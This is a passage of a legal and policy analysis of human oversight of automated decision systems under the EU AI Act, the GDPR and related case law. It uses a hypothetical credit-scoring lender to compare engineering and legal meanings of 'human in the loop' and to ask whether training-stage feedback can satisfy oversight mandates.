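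The European Commission's guidance is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. Consultation ran until 23 July, and a newsletter issue, EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it leaves compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to later guidelines. This does little to help the lender, which can already tell that its scoring model is high-risk and needs to know how to oversee it.

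### Who has to counter automation bias

Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. It makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff, who oversee the system. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload, training and working conditions. If the lender bought its model and gave officers 2.4 minutes per file, an on-screen warning from the provider would probably do little good.

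Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers also have a duty to make their reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as the deployers control its causes. They base this on Article 26, which requires "necessary" competence, training and support, and which they interpret in light of Article 14's concern with automation bias. They call this reading plausible, and it seems sensible, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for some of the main causes of the bias. But the articles don't apply yet, so courts haven't had a chance to confirm it.

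It is also unclear how much a provider must do to make reviewers aware of over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a line to the manual saying that people tend to trust scores too much should not be enough if it changes nothing, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They also point out that the Act mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error, which gives providers an incentive to design systems that encourage reviewers to reject too many outputs. This would harm deployers and people such as an applicant whom the model would rightly have approved.

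Automation bias would be difficult to prove. An officer who wrongly follows one score may simply have made a mistake, so a claimant would usually need to show a pattern across many decisions. Repeating the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the documentation and logs, for example by using time stamps to assess whether reviewers were paying attention.

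There may be no agreed answer to whether a decision is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. This suggests unfairness by the provider's standard, but the deployer may still judge the process fair. The reviewer is not bound by the provider's figure and has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on statistics. If people disagree about whether the system was wrong, it is hard to show that a reviewer trusted it too much.

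### Why Article 14 does not settle Article 22

The lender could comply with Article 14 and still make 9,500 solely automated decisions a day. Its officers might be well trained and able to override any refusal, but nobody looks at those cases before the decision is made. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in the decision.

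Laux and Ruschemeier apply a similar argument to the cases that officers do handle. The AI Act's oversight rules govern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its use. Under *SCHUFA*, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how much the score determined the outcome. An officer could therefore have the training and authority that the AI Act requires, and know about automation bias, yet follow the score so consistently that the decision still counts as automated.

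If an officer really decides every case, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the scoring model is still high-risk and Article 14 will apply to it. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in a 2021 joint opinion that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for Article 22. That is compatible with Laux and Ruschemeier's argument, because good oversight makes real human decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

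### Checklists, experiments and deliberate errors

An auditor can use a checklist or an experiment to assess whether oversight complies with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two methods. A checklist might ask whether there is a stop button, whether the reviewers have had adequate training, and whether they have been told about their tendency to trust AI too much. Using one takes little effort, but a lender could tick every box while its officers missed most of the model's errors. An auditor could also keep adding items almost without limit, such as reviewers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

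An experiment can measure whether oversight works. Reviewers oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether the reviewers notice errors, intervene when necessary and correct the output accurately. This takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to a different workplace. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the experiment, for example after a model update or a change of staff.

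Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, perhaps by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That may lead to too few experiments, because a checklist can give a clear answer even when oversight is poor. It would be better to choose the method according to the requirement. An auditor can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but must observe what officers do when the model is wrong to find out whether they resist automation bias.

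AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the provider adds a function that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer analyses how its reviewers respond, both before launch and as training. In AESIA's example of a system that awards public aid, the software proposes an amount out of line with a family's income. The official has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct range, which is harder than only rejecting it.

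AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error. The restriction protects applicants but makes the test less realistic, because reviewers who know they are in a test will probably pay more attention than usual. The testers in Anthropic's trial, by contrast, did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

### A worked test for the lender

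Suppose the lender sets up a copy of its review queue that can't send anything to applicants. Senior underwriters fill it with 500 old applications, the same number as on a normal day. They have checked that the model's recommendation is right in 350 of them and made it wrong in the other 150, for instance by adding a missed payment to the model's data when the bank statement shows that the applicant paid on time. The share of errors matches the real queue's 30 per cent because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

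Ten officers review 50 files each, with the usual 9.6 minutes per file, and don't know which ones contain errors. They overturn 90 of the 150 wrong recommendations and 35 of the 350 right ones. The catch rate h is 90/150, or 60 per cent, and the false-alarm rate f is 10 per cent. With n planted errors, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is

h ± 1.96 × √( h(1 − h) / n )

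With h = 0.6 and n = 150, this gives 0.60 ± 0.08, so the catch rate is probably between 52 and 68 per cent. For the 350 correct files, the same formula gives a false-alarm rate between 7 and 13 per cent.

When the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time, review reduces errors only if h/f is greater than 2.3. Even the least favourable ends of the two ranges give a ratio of 52/13, or 4, so the lender can be fairly confident that review reduces errors of this kind in this queue.

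The formula assumes that the results are independent, but each officer reviewed 15 of the planted errors, and a weak officer may miss most of them. If results from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the catch rate increases by a factor of 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.4. The range for the catch rate widens to 48–72 per cent, and the range for false alarms to 3–17 per cent. The least favourable ratio is then just under 3, which is still enough.

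The test is much less precise for individual officers. If an officer catches 9 of 15 errors, the 95 per cent range for their catch rate is roughly 35 to 85 per cent, which is far too wide to justify disciplining anyone. To measure the whole team's catch rate to within 5 percentage points, the lender would need about 370 planted errors, even if the results were independent.

The planted errors were also easier to recognise than many real ones, because a document in the file contradicted the model. The 60 per cent therefore applies to mistakes an officer can find by reading the file. The rate for wrongful refusals in general may be much lower.

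The Act gives no minimum catch rate, so the lender can't tell from this result alone whether its oversight is effective enough. It can learn more by comparing designs. Suppose it repeats the test with new files and a screen that hides the score until the officer records a provisional decision. If the officers now catch 108 of 150 errors, or 72 per cent, the gain is 12 percentage points, with a range of about 1 to 23 before allowing for differences between officers. The new screen probably helps, but the lender should repeat the test before relying on it.

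## Where the legal and engineering meanings diverge

Suppose the lender could either hold each refusal until an officer approves it or send it after 24 hours unless an officer objects. An engineer could say that both designs have a human in the loop in the run-time sense, and many lawyers would agree. But if all the officers were off sick, the approval design would send no refusals and the veto design would send every one.

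Baum and Laux base their account on the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

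Older classifications treat the difference as a matter of degree. A well-known scale from 2000, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, has ten levels of increasing machine authority. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the human's role changes in kind between those two levels, although the scale counts the change as one more step.

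Their test ignores how much thought the person gives to a case. An officer who has to click "approve" is in the loop even if they never open a file, because nothing happens without the click. An officer who studies every outgoing refusal is only on the loop if the refusals would go out anyway. This departs from the usual ranking, which treats in-the-loop control as the strongest kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes it that way, but adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases.

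The lender's review queue as a whole fits neither definition. Officers aren't in the loop, because the software decides 95 per cent of cases without them, nor on the loop, because the referred cases wait for their decision. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. They describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver's position differs for each function. The lender's queue likewise has to be split by applicant, which puts an officer in the loop for 500 people a day and at most on the loop for the other 9,500.

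### Article 14 and the person on the loop

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a person on the loop rather than in it. They reason that overseeing a process means monitoring it and stepping in when something goes wrong, whereas a person whose approval the process needs is part of the process. They therefore define a human overseer as someone who can intervene from outside, has systematic preparation, and has a real capacity to reduce the system's risks substantially.

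A lender could have a person approve every loan decision and still have no oversight. Officers who sign everything might all fail to notice that the model has started refusing twice as many freelancers. A lender that doesn't require individual approvals, but has trained staff who monitor the model and can halt it, might protect applicants better.

Lawyers commonly use the term differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as someone "involved in a single, particular decision" made with an algorithm. Their definition includes people who can intervene but don't have to. It doesn't require the person to be effective, because they want it to cover the ineffective humans that laws often put in the loop. Under this definition, an officer with an override button is in the loop, whereas Baum and Laux would place the same officer on the loop.

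Article 14 also does not fit the theory neatly. The two people who must confirm a remote biometric match under its fifth paragraph are gates, and so is anyone who validates every action of a high-risk system, as Spain's AI supervisor recommends. Baum and Laux could reply that confirming a match is a separate duty that is merely listed under oversight, and they say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms. That is a fair answer, but it makes their claim a proposal for clearer usage, which courts may not adopt.

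The contrast with Article 22 of the GDPR depends on that article's wording. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that processing is automated if it happens "without human intervention". On a literal reading, a person's signature would be enough to avoid the article. Regulators' guidelines and the *SCHUFA* ruling already require more than a signature, so in practice Article 22 requires somebody to think about the decision before it takes effect. The gap between the two articles is therefore narrower than their wording suggests.

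Researchers have started to use the distinction anyway. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts it for a study in which tutors review students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers.

### One officer in two roles

A small lender may have nobody to oversee the model except the officers who decide the referred cases. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles but think the combination creates conflicts. An officer who decides cases all day gets to know the model well but also comes to depend on it. Halting the model would add thousands of files to that officer's queue, which gives the officer an incentive to overlook faults.

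They suggest two remedies. The lender can add oversight by someone who doesn't decide cases, such as a head of credit who looks for patterns across all the refusals. It can also design the officers' screen to show where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark, which should disrupt the habit of agreeing with the score.

An officer may also learn to see applicants the way the model does, and neither remedy fully addresses this. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the evidence probably could. Their contrasting example is a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger developed through long use of an intensive-care warning system. The clinician can override an alert, but the judgement behind the override comes partly from the system. A loan officer hired after the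 model's launch might be in the same position. That officer's overrides would be real decisions, but a weaker check on the model than those of an underwriter who learned the job without it.

### How many questions the software asks

Two people in the same causal position can have very different amounts of influence. Chiodo and colleagues measure this using the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with whatever answer it gets. Here the source is a person, who may well answer wrongly.

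They count only "real queries", in which different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. If the lender's software asks an officer for comments and then refuses the loan whatever the officer writes, the query isn't real. A power to stop the process doesn't count as one either. The number of real queries separates the three run-time set-ups introduced earlier:

- Trivial monitoring has none, so the input alone determines any output. It corresponds to what mathematicians call a total function.
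- An endpoint action has exactly one, and corresponds to a many-one reduction.
- An involved interaction has several, with no limit on the number fixed in advance, and corresponds to a Turing reduction.

In their route-planning example, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route answers no real query, while a driver who picks from a list of routes answers one query. In an involved interaction, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the software asks when they are travelling, when they need to arrive and what they have to bring, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. It may then recommend taking the train, or travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

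A driver who answers a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions gives the same information as one who chooses once from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes. Chiodo and colleagues therefore place such a list between an endpoint action and a fully involved interaction. They also point out that people can answer 20 questions but can't compare a million routes, so two set-ups that are nearly equivalent in theory can be very different to use.

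The theory neatly explains *SCHUFA*. A bank employee who receives a credit score and decides on the loan appears to perform an endpoint action. But if the employee approves everyone above a certain score and refuses everyone below it, one line of code could replace them, and the set-up amounts to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues say this put SCHUFA in breach of the GDPR. That overstates the outcome, because the Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether the scoring was lawful.

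The paper's remedy is an involved interaction in which the software would prompt employees to say, for instance, whether an applicant's postcode is relevant or what should stand in for a missing credit history. This might work for a lender that built its own model. It would be awkward for a credit agency, because its customers' employees would have to answer questions in the middle of the agency's calculation. Employees could also answer by rote, as the paper concedes.

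### Explanation against responsibility

More questions should make a decision easier to explain, because each one reveals something about what the software is doing and the answers go into a log. Chiodo and colleagues argue that more questions also make it harder to say who is responsible, and call this trade-off unavoidable.

Suppose the lender's model puts an applicant's chance of default at 7 per cent, and two officers then answer one question each. One wrongly describes the applicant's income as irregular, and the other wrongly marks a late payment as unexplained. Each answer adds 2 percentage points, so the estimate rises to 11 per cent, above the 10 per cent cut-off, and the software refuses the loan. If either officer had answered correctly, the estimate would have been 9 per cent, under the cut-off. The refusal therefore depended on both mistakes and on the engineer's decision to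 give each answer a weight of 2 points. The log fully explains this refusal. If a single officer had simply signed a refusal at 11 per cent, the log would contain one name and very little explanation.

"Unavoidable" is probably too strong. The lender can rerun the software with each answer changed to see how much each one contributed. This is harder if an answer affects which questions come next, because nobody knows how the officer would have answered questions the software never asked. The trade-off is therefore fairly mild unless the conversation is long and branching.

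For cases where nobody can separate the contributions, Chiodo and colleagues look to English law on mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Some workers had breathed asbestos in several jobs and couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords held employers liable in proportion to how much each had added to the risk. Parliament then let victims recover the full sum from any one employer, who could claim a share from the others. By analogy, a lender that gave its officers ten seconds per file would share liability for their mistakes, because it had made those mistakes more likely.

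### Why lawmakers add a person

Engineers usually put a person into a system to reduce errors or obtain labels. Lawmakers have a wider range of reasons, and Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles a human might play.

Some roles concern how well the system works. In a corrective role, the human fixes factual errors, adapts a general rule to unusual circumstances or counteracts bias. In a resilience role, the human takes over or shuts the system down when it fails. In a friction role, the human slows the process, which limits how much damage a fast system can do. In an interface role, the human links the system to its users.

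Other roles concern the person affected. A human in a justificatory role gives reasons for the decision, and one in a dignitary role spares people from having a machine alone decide something important about them. An accountability role ensures that somebody answers for the outcome. The two remaining roles require no contribution to the decision. A "stand-in" shows that the organisation has done something about automation, and a "warm body" is there to preserve a human job.

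The corrective role can matter a great deal. Michigan used software called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. Even 44 per cent is a terrible error rate, and the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways.

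"Humans in the Loop" argues that lawmakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They add a human to supply the flexibility and understanding of context that a machine lacks, but overlook how the machine changes the human's job. A loan officer who once learned about applicants' circumstances by interviewing them now spends the day checking scores, and has less chance to use the ability lawmakers were counting on. The combined system can end up with the slowness of a person and the rigidity of a program.

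Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role and then regulate the whole system, including the interface and the human's training and working conditions. Specifying the role matters because different roles can conflict. An officer who is there to slow decisions down can't also clear a queue quickly, and one who has to justify a refusal without knowing how the model reached it can only make up a reason afterwards.

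The roles also need different measures of success. Planted errors can test whether an officer corrects the model, but not whether an applicant felt that someone had listened. That feeling may be the point of a dignitary role, even if the refusal stands. Engineers tend to overlook this because they rarely include a human for that reason.

### The moral crumple zone

Holding the human accountable is fair if that person had the power, information and time to decide. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and managed it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

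One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating them as the whole explanation.

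In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues recount that criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, despite allegations that Uber's technology was flawed and its safety culture poor. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had asked one person to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do, which people are known to do badly.

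Some lawyers would ask who had control before assigning blame. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an argument, based on Spanish and French law, that the person who signs off on a decision may not have control over it. Under this argument, a person has effective control only if they have the relevant information, understand how the system works, can realistically disagree with it and have the power to intervene. Silva Urdaneta adds that an operator's lack of control does not automatically make the deployer or provider liable. A court would still have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered and whether they caused the harm.

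An underwriter who labels training data runs much less risk of becoming a crumple zone than an officer whose name may be on hundreds of refusals a day, because the underwriter's name isn't on any refusals.

### The two meanings side by side

Engineers and lawyers disagree most about which cases need human review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine learning systems, finds that constant expert review is expensive and tiring, and that reviewers apply different standards. It recommends selective oversight but leaves open which cases should come first and who should review them. An engineer would see selective oversight as a sensible way to ration reviewers' time. A lawyer would point out that applicants whose cases are not reviewed have the same rights as those whose cases are.

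| | Engineering meaning | Legal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What the human acts on | The model, through labels and comparisons, or an output it is unsure about | A decision about an identified person |
| When | Before launch, between versions, or while a referred case waits | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards if the person asks |
| Who the human is | Anyone who gives reliable answers, including an outside contractor | Someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome |
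| Which cases | Those where an answer improves the model or prevents errors most cheaply | Every significant decision, or every one that a person contests |
| Whom the work serves | The developer and the system's users in general | The person whom the decision affects |
| How to measure success | Accuracy gained for each label or hour of review | Evidence that someone really considered the case |
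| What failure looks like | Noisy or biased labels, or a queue that keeps growing | A signature with no judgement behind it |

The table describes typical cases. A review queue can meet both sets of requirements for the files in it. Article 14 is closer to the engineering meaning than Article 22 is, because it covers the system as well as individual decisions.

### Four versions of the lender

Suppose the lender adopts one of four arrangements and uses no other human involvement.

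| Arrangement | Engineering meaning | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act, once it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters label training data only | In the loop, during training | All decisions are solely automated | Fails, because nobody can intervene in use |
| Officers decide the 5% of cases referred to them | In the loop, at run time | Outside the article for the 5%, if review is real | Could comply, if officers can also override and stop the rest |
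| An officer signs every refusal in seconds | In the loop, as an approval gate | Refusals are probably still solely automated | Probably fails, because nobody has time to interpret the output |
| An officer fully reconsiders refusals on appeal | Out of the loop, unless corrections go into training | The original decision is solely automated, but the applicant has a remedy | Partly complies, but someone must also monitor the system |

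An engineer would say the lender whose underwriters only label data has a human in the loop, and a lawyer would say it doesn't. Crootof and colleagues read the GDPR as concerned with a person who takes part while the algorithm is in use, not while it is being designed or trained. The underwriters may have labeled the data very well, but applicants can't ask them to review a refusal.

The lender that refers 5 per cent of cases is the easiest to misjudge, because officers do decide some applications. The lender might argue that its process as a whole isn't solely automated, since people handle all the difficult cases. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identify this as a weakness in how Article 22 works and warn of "selective automation on subsets of data subjects", which can happen even where human input is generally adequate. Mireille Hildebrandt explains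 in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, that adding human input for people in general can still leave some of them without its protection.

The lender could also argue that its managers took part in the other 9,500 decisions by choosing the thresholds. The managers did influence those decisions, but only by setting a rule. When they set the cut-off at 10 per cent, they knew nothing about the individual applicants the software would later refuse. Since the right belongs to each applicant, the decisions on the 95 per cent who were not referred are very likely to be solely automated, at least where the outcome is a refusal.

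Binns and Veale also doubt whether Article 22 adequately protects the referred 5 per cent. It applies to the final decision in a chain, but an earlier automated step may already have shaped the options the officer sees. *SCHUFA* has since closed part of this gap by treating an influential score as a decision, but the ruling doesn't clearly cover less direct effects, such as an officer's assumption that any file in the queue must have something wrong with it.

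Signing every refusal takes little time. If the software refuses 4,000 people a day, each of ten officers signs 400 refusals, which takes a little over an hour at ten seconds each. For Baum and Laux, these officers are in the loop because no refusal goes out without them. For Chiodo and colleagues, they do no more than trivial monitoring if they can only hold a refusal back. Regulators would probably see their role as a token gesture. The engineer should be unhappy too, because 4,000 thoughtless confirmations a day would be worthless as training data. This arrangement also creates the clearest moral crumple zone, because the lender can answer any complaint by naming the officer who signed.

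The appeal is the form of oversight that helps the individual applicant most, but it fits the causal account least well. Baum and Laux describe after-the-fact oversight as correcting a system's future behaviour, whereas an officer who grants an appeal changes a decision that has already taken effect. The simplest solution is to treat the appeal as a new process with the officer as its gate, since the refusal stands until the officer decides otherwise. Article 22 similarly separates the appeal from the original decision.

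## Whether human feedback in training can satisfy a legal mandate

A lender whose underwriters only label training data has nobody who can reopen a rejected loan application. Its lawyer could still argue that the underwriters provide human oversight, and that argument has some merit.

### The case for yes

Article 14 of the AI Act gives some support to the argument that human feedback in training can satisfy the mandate, because it concerns the system's design and apparently lets a provider rely on built-in measures alone. If underwriters spend months correcting how a model treats freelancers, the provider has arguably built the underwriters' judgement into every later score.

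Baum and Laux also recognise an "anticipatory" form of control, in which a person sets limits before the system operates. They think it could still work for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to check them as they go.

The best argument for counting feedback in training is that it may prevent more wrong decisions than reviewing individual files. Suppose better labels from the underwriters cut the scoring model's error rate from 8 to 6 per cent. That prevents 200 wrong decisions among a day's 10,000. On the figures used earlier, the ten loan officers correct 90 errors in their queue of 500 but introduce 35, for a net reduction of 55. Officers with 29 seconds per file might prevent none. If the law exists to protect applicants, it seems odd to count the officers' reviews but not the underwriters' labelling.

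The lawyer could add that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify when a person must take part. On this view, a decision is based "solely" on automated processing only if no human judgement went into it. This model's decisions would not meet that description, because it learned from underwriters which applications are unsound.

### Oversight while the system is in use

The design duty in the AI Act is meant to let people oversee the system while it is in use. A built-in measure counts if it helps someone do that. The screen that initially hides the score qualifies, because the officer uses it to check the model. A label on an old file changes the model but does not help anyone oversee it.

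Article 14 also directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. One of those requirements, Article 10, already covers labelling. If the lender also counted labelling as oversight, it would be relying on labelling to catch the mistakes that labelling had left.

Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system. Suppose that the day after a lender's quarterly retraining of its model, a bank starts sending the lender faulty data that makes punctual payments look late, and the model wrongly refuses 40 applicants a day. An officer who notices can halt the automatic refusals the same day. Underwriters who label new examples each quarter would not see these cases for about 60 working days, by which time the model would have wrongly refused 2,400 people. Relabelling might not help, since the fault is in the bank's data.

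The lawyer's argument has some merit on how much oversight is needed. Article 14 requires measures to match the system's risks, and a better-trained model poses fewer of them. Good labelling could therefore justify fewer officers or less frequent checks, but it could hardly justify having nobody able to intervene. No court has interpreted the article yet, but the words "in use" are hard to read any other way.

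### Baum and Laux's conditions for anticipatory control

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of corrective control by timing. In synchronous control, a person can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous control, a person studies past outputs and changes how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory control, a person sets the limits in advance. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

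Since every design choice limits what a system later does, they need a way to tell anticipatory control from ordinary design. They set three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The control acts on a live decision process, during the period when the provider has the system in operation.
- It concerns a specific deployment rather than the system's behaviour in general.
- The person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits.

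Baum and Laux consider revision the most important of these. The table applies the conditions to four kinds of human work.

| Human work | Live process | Specific deployment | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters label old files once, before launch | No | Yes | No |
| Contractors compare a general chatbot's outputs | Only if the developer repeats the work after release | No | Only if the developer repeats the work after release |
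| Underwriters study refusals each quarter and relabel examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers review results and revise the 10 per cent cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most training-stage feedback, including most RLHF, therefore doesn't meet all three conditions. Quarterly relabelling does, but it is doubtful that a label counts as a limit. The software must apply the managers' cut-off, whereas the effect of one label depends on all the others. An underwriter who marks 300 freelancers as sound can't be sure that the model will approve the next one.

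Passing the test would not settle the legal question either, because Baum and Laux leave open whether anticipatory control amounts to human oversight. An underwriter who labels data could also oversee the model, with a dashboard and the authority to halt it, but then the monitoring and the authority would satisfy the Act, not the labelling.

They also accept that anticipatory control does not involve deciding individual cases. A person who sets limits in advance judges whether the range of permitted decisions is acceptable. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the human is out of the loop if a model scores an applicant without human input and nobody can interrupt it, however many people labelled its training data.

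### A hearing for one applicant

The lawyer's reading of "solely" would leave Article 22 with nothing to cover, because people choose the data, method and purpose of every model, and those choices involve some human judgement. The GDPR gives automatic credit refusals as an example of what the article covers, even though people must have built the software that issues them. The EU's Court of Justice also treated SCHUFA's score as an automated decision, although people had designed the scoring method.

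UK law is more explicit. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, set out in *Rights of the data subject*, the human involvement must be "in the taking of the decision". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, adds that merely designing or building a system doesn't count, because design happens long before any decision about a person and can't alter a specific outcome. Someone who only enters the data for the system to process doesn't count either. The guidance doesn't mention labelling, but labelling is part of building a model. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, so the wording could still change.

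The draft makes one exception for people who act in advance. If a person sets a simple rule and the software only applies it, the person has made the decision. The ICO's example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept. A lender's rule against lending to anyone under 18 would probably qualify. The 10 per cent cut-off would not, even though managers chose it, because the software first has to evaluate the applicant to produce the score. Labelling is even further from the exception because the underwriters never state a rule.

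A minister could in theory make regulations under Article 22D, subject to Parliament's approval, that count labelling as human involvement. The text on its face allows this, but it would be hard to reconcile with the reason the ICO gives.

Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR is even harder for the lender to satisfy through training. An underwriter who finished labelling last year can't listen to an applicant explain that a payment was late because of a hospital stay. The human intervention must also come from the controller, and if the lender bought its model, the labellers may have worked for the software company, which isn't the controller of the loan decision.

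The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes the equivalent UK right as a review of the individual case, with a real possibility that the outcome will change. Random checks don't satisfy the right, because the person affected doesn't start them. The organisation must normally act on a request within a month. A quarterly labelling round would miss that deadline for many applicants, even if the underwriters happened to pick their files.

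The ICO advises organisations to analyse the results of such reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

Colorado also separates reviewing a decision from building the model. Its new law, which covers lending, replaced an act that regulated "high-risk" AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who can approve, modify or override the decision. That person must consider the relevant primary evidence available, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand its limitations and the main factors behind it. Someone who gave feedback in training but never saw the applicant's bank statements can't do this.

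Under the same statute's section on developers, a company that sells a scoring model must describe the categories of data used to train it and give instructions for human review. A lender that builds a model only for its own use isn't a developer, so it doesn't have to document the training data, but it must still offer applicants a review. However, it has to do so only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which seriously weakens the applicants' right.

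Applicants can ask a Colorado lender to correct inaccurate facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If an underwriter labelled someone's old application "unsound", the lender could probably refuse to change the label, since it records an opinion.

### The passenger-data judgment

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) considered both human control of a screening system and human review of its results. The case concerned an EU directive on airline booking data. Each member state has a passenger information unit that automatically checks travellers' data against databases of wanted people and against "pre-determined" criteria, to find anyone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting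 it narrowly.

The Court began with the criteria, which the directive requires to be pre-determined. This requirement rules out AI in "self-learning systems" that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. People must also review them regularly and use experience to reduce false matches.

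The Court then held that the unit must review each individual passenger's positive match "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police or another authority. The unit must not pass on a match if the review produces no reasonable suspicion or if there is reason to believe the processing gave a discriminatory result. States must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the unit must document each review. An authority can't rely only on the automated result to make a decision that seriously affects someone, and where appropriate it must give preference to the human review.

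The judgment requires the unit to set criteria that don't discriminate and that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible. The unit must still review each match for errors and discrimination. Careful human work on the system therefore doesn't replace human review of each case. The lender's lawyer wants labelling, which is work on the system, to replace that review.

The two duties depend on each other. The Court warned that machine learning could make individual review "redundant", because it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. Suppose officials have chosen three criteria: booking late, paying in cash and taking an indirect route. An analyst who knows that a passenger was flagged for meeting them can find out that the passenger is travelling to a funeral and took the only seat left. If an opaque model produces only the word "match", the analyst has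 nothing to test. Controlling the system makes proper review possible, but somebody still has to review each case.

Opacity also threatens the passenger's right to go to court. The Court required that a person be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. The authorities needn't disclose the criteria at that stage, but a court that hears the case must be able to examine them.

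It is uncertain how far *Ligue des droits humains* excludes machine learning. The judgment clearly bars a system that rewrites its own criteria without human review. A model whose parameters stay fixed until people retrain and approve it each quarter doesn't change itself in that way. But *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, describes the passage as aimed at limiting self-learning algorithms in the development of criteria, a description that could also cover such a model. Human feedback would help answer the Court's concern about unsupervised change, but it would do little about opacity, since a model trained on human labels can be as hard to understand as any other.

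The judgment doesn't oblige the lender to review every refusal. The directive expressly requires individual review of matches, while the GDPR lets a lender automate decisions if an exception applies. A false match can also expose a traveller to a police investigation. But the Court's reasoning isn't limited to passenger data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), an earlier case about traffic and location data from communications, the Court also required a person to re-examine any positive result before the authorities took a measure against someone.

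### What each practice contributes

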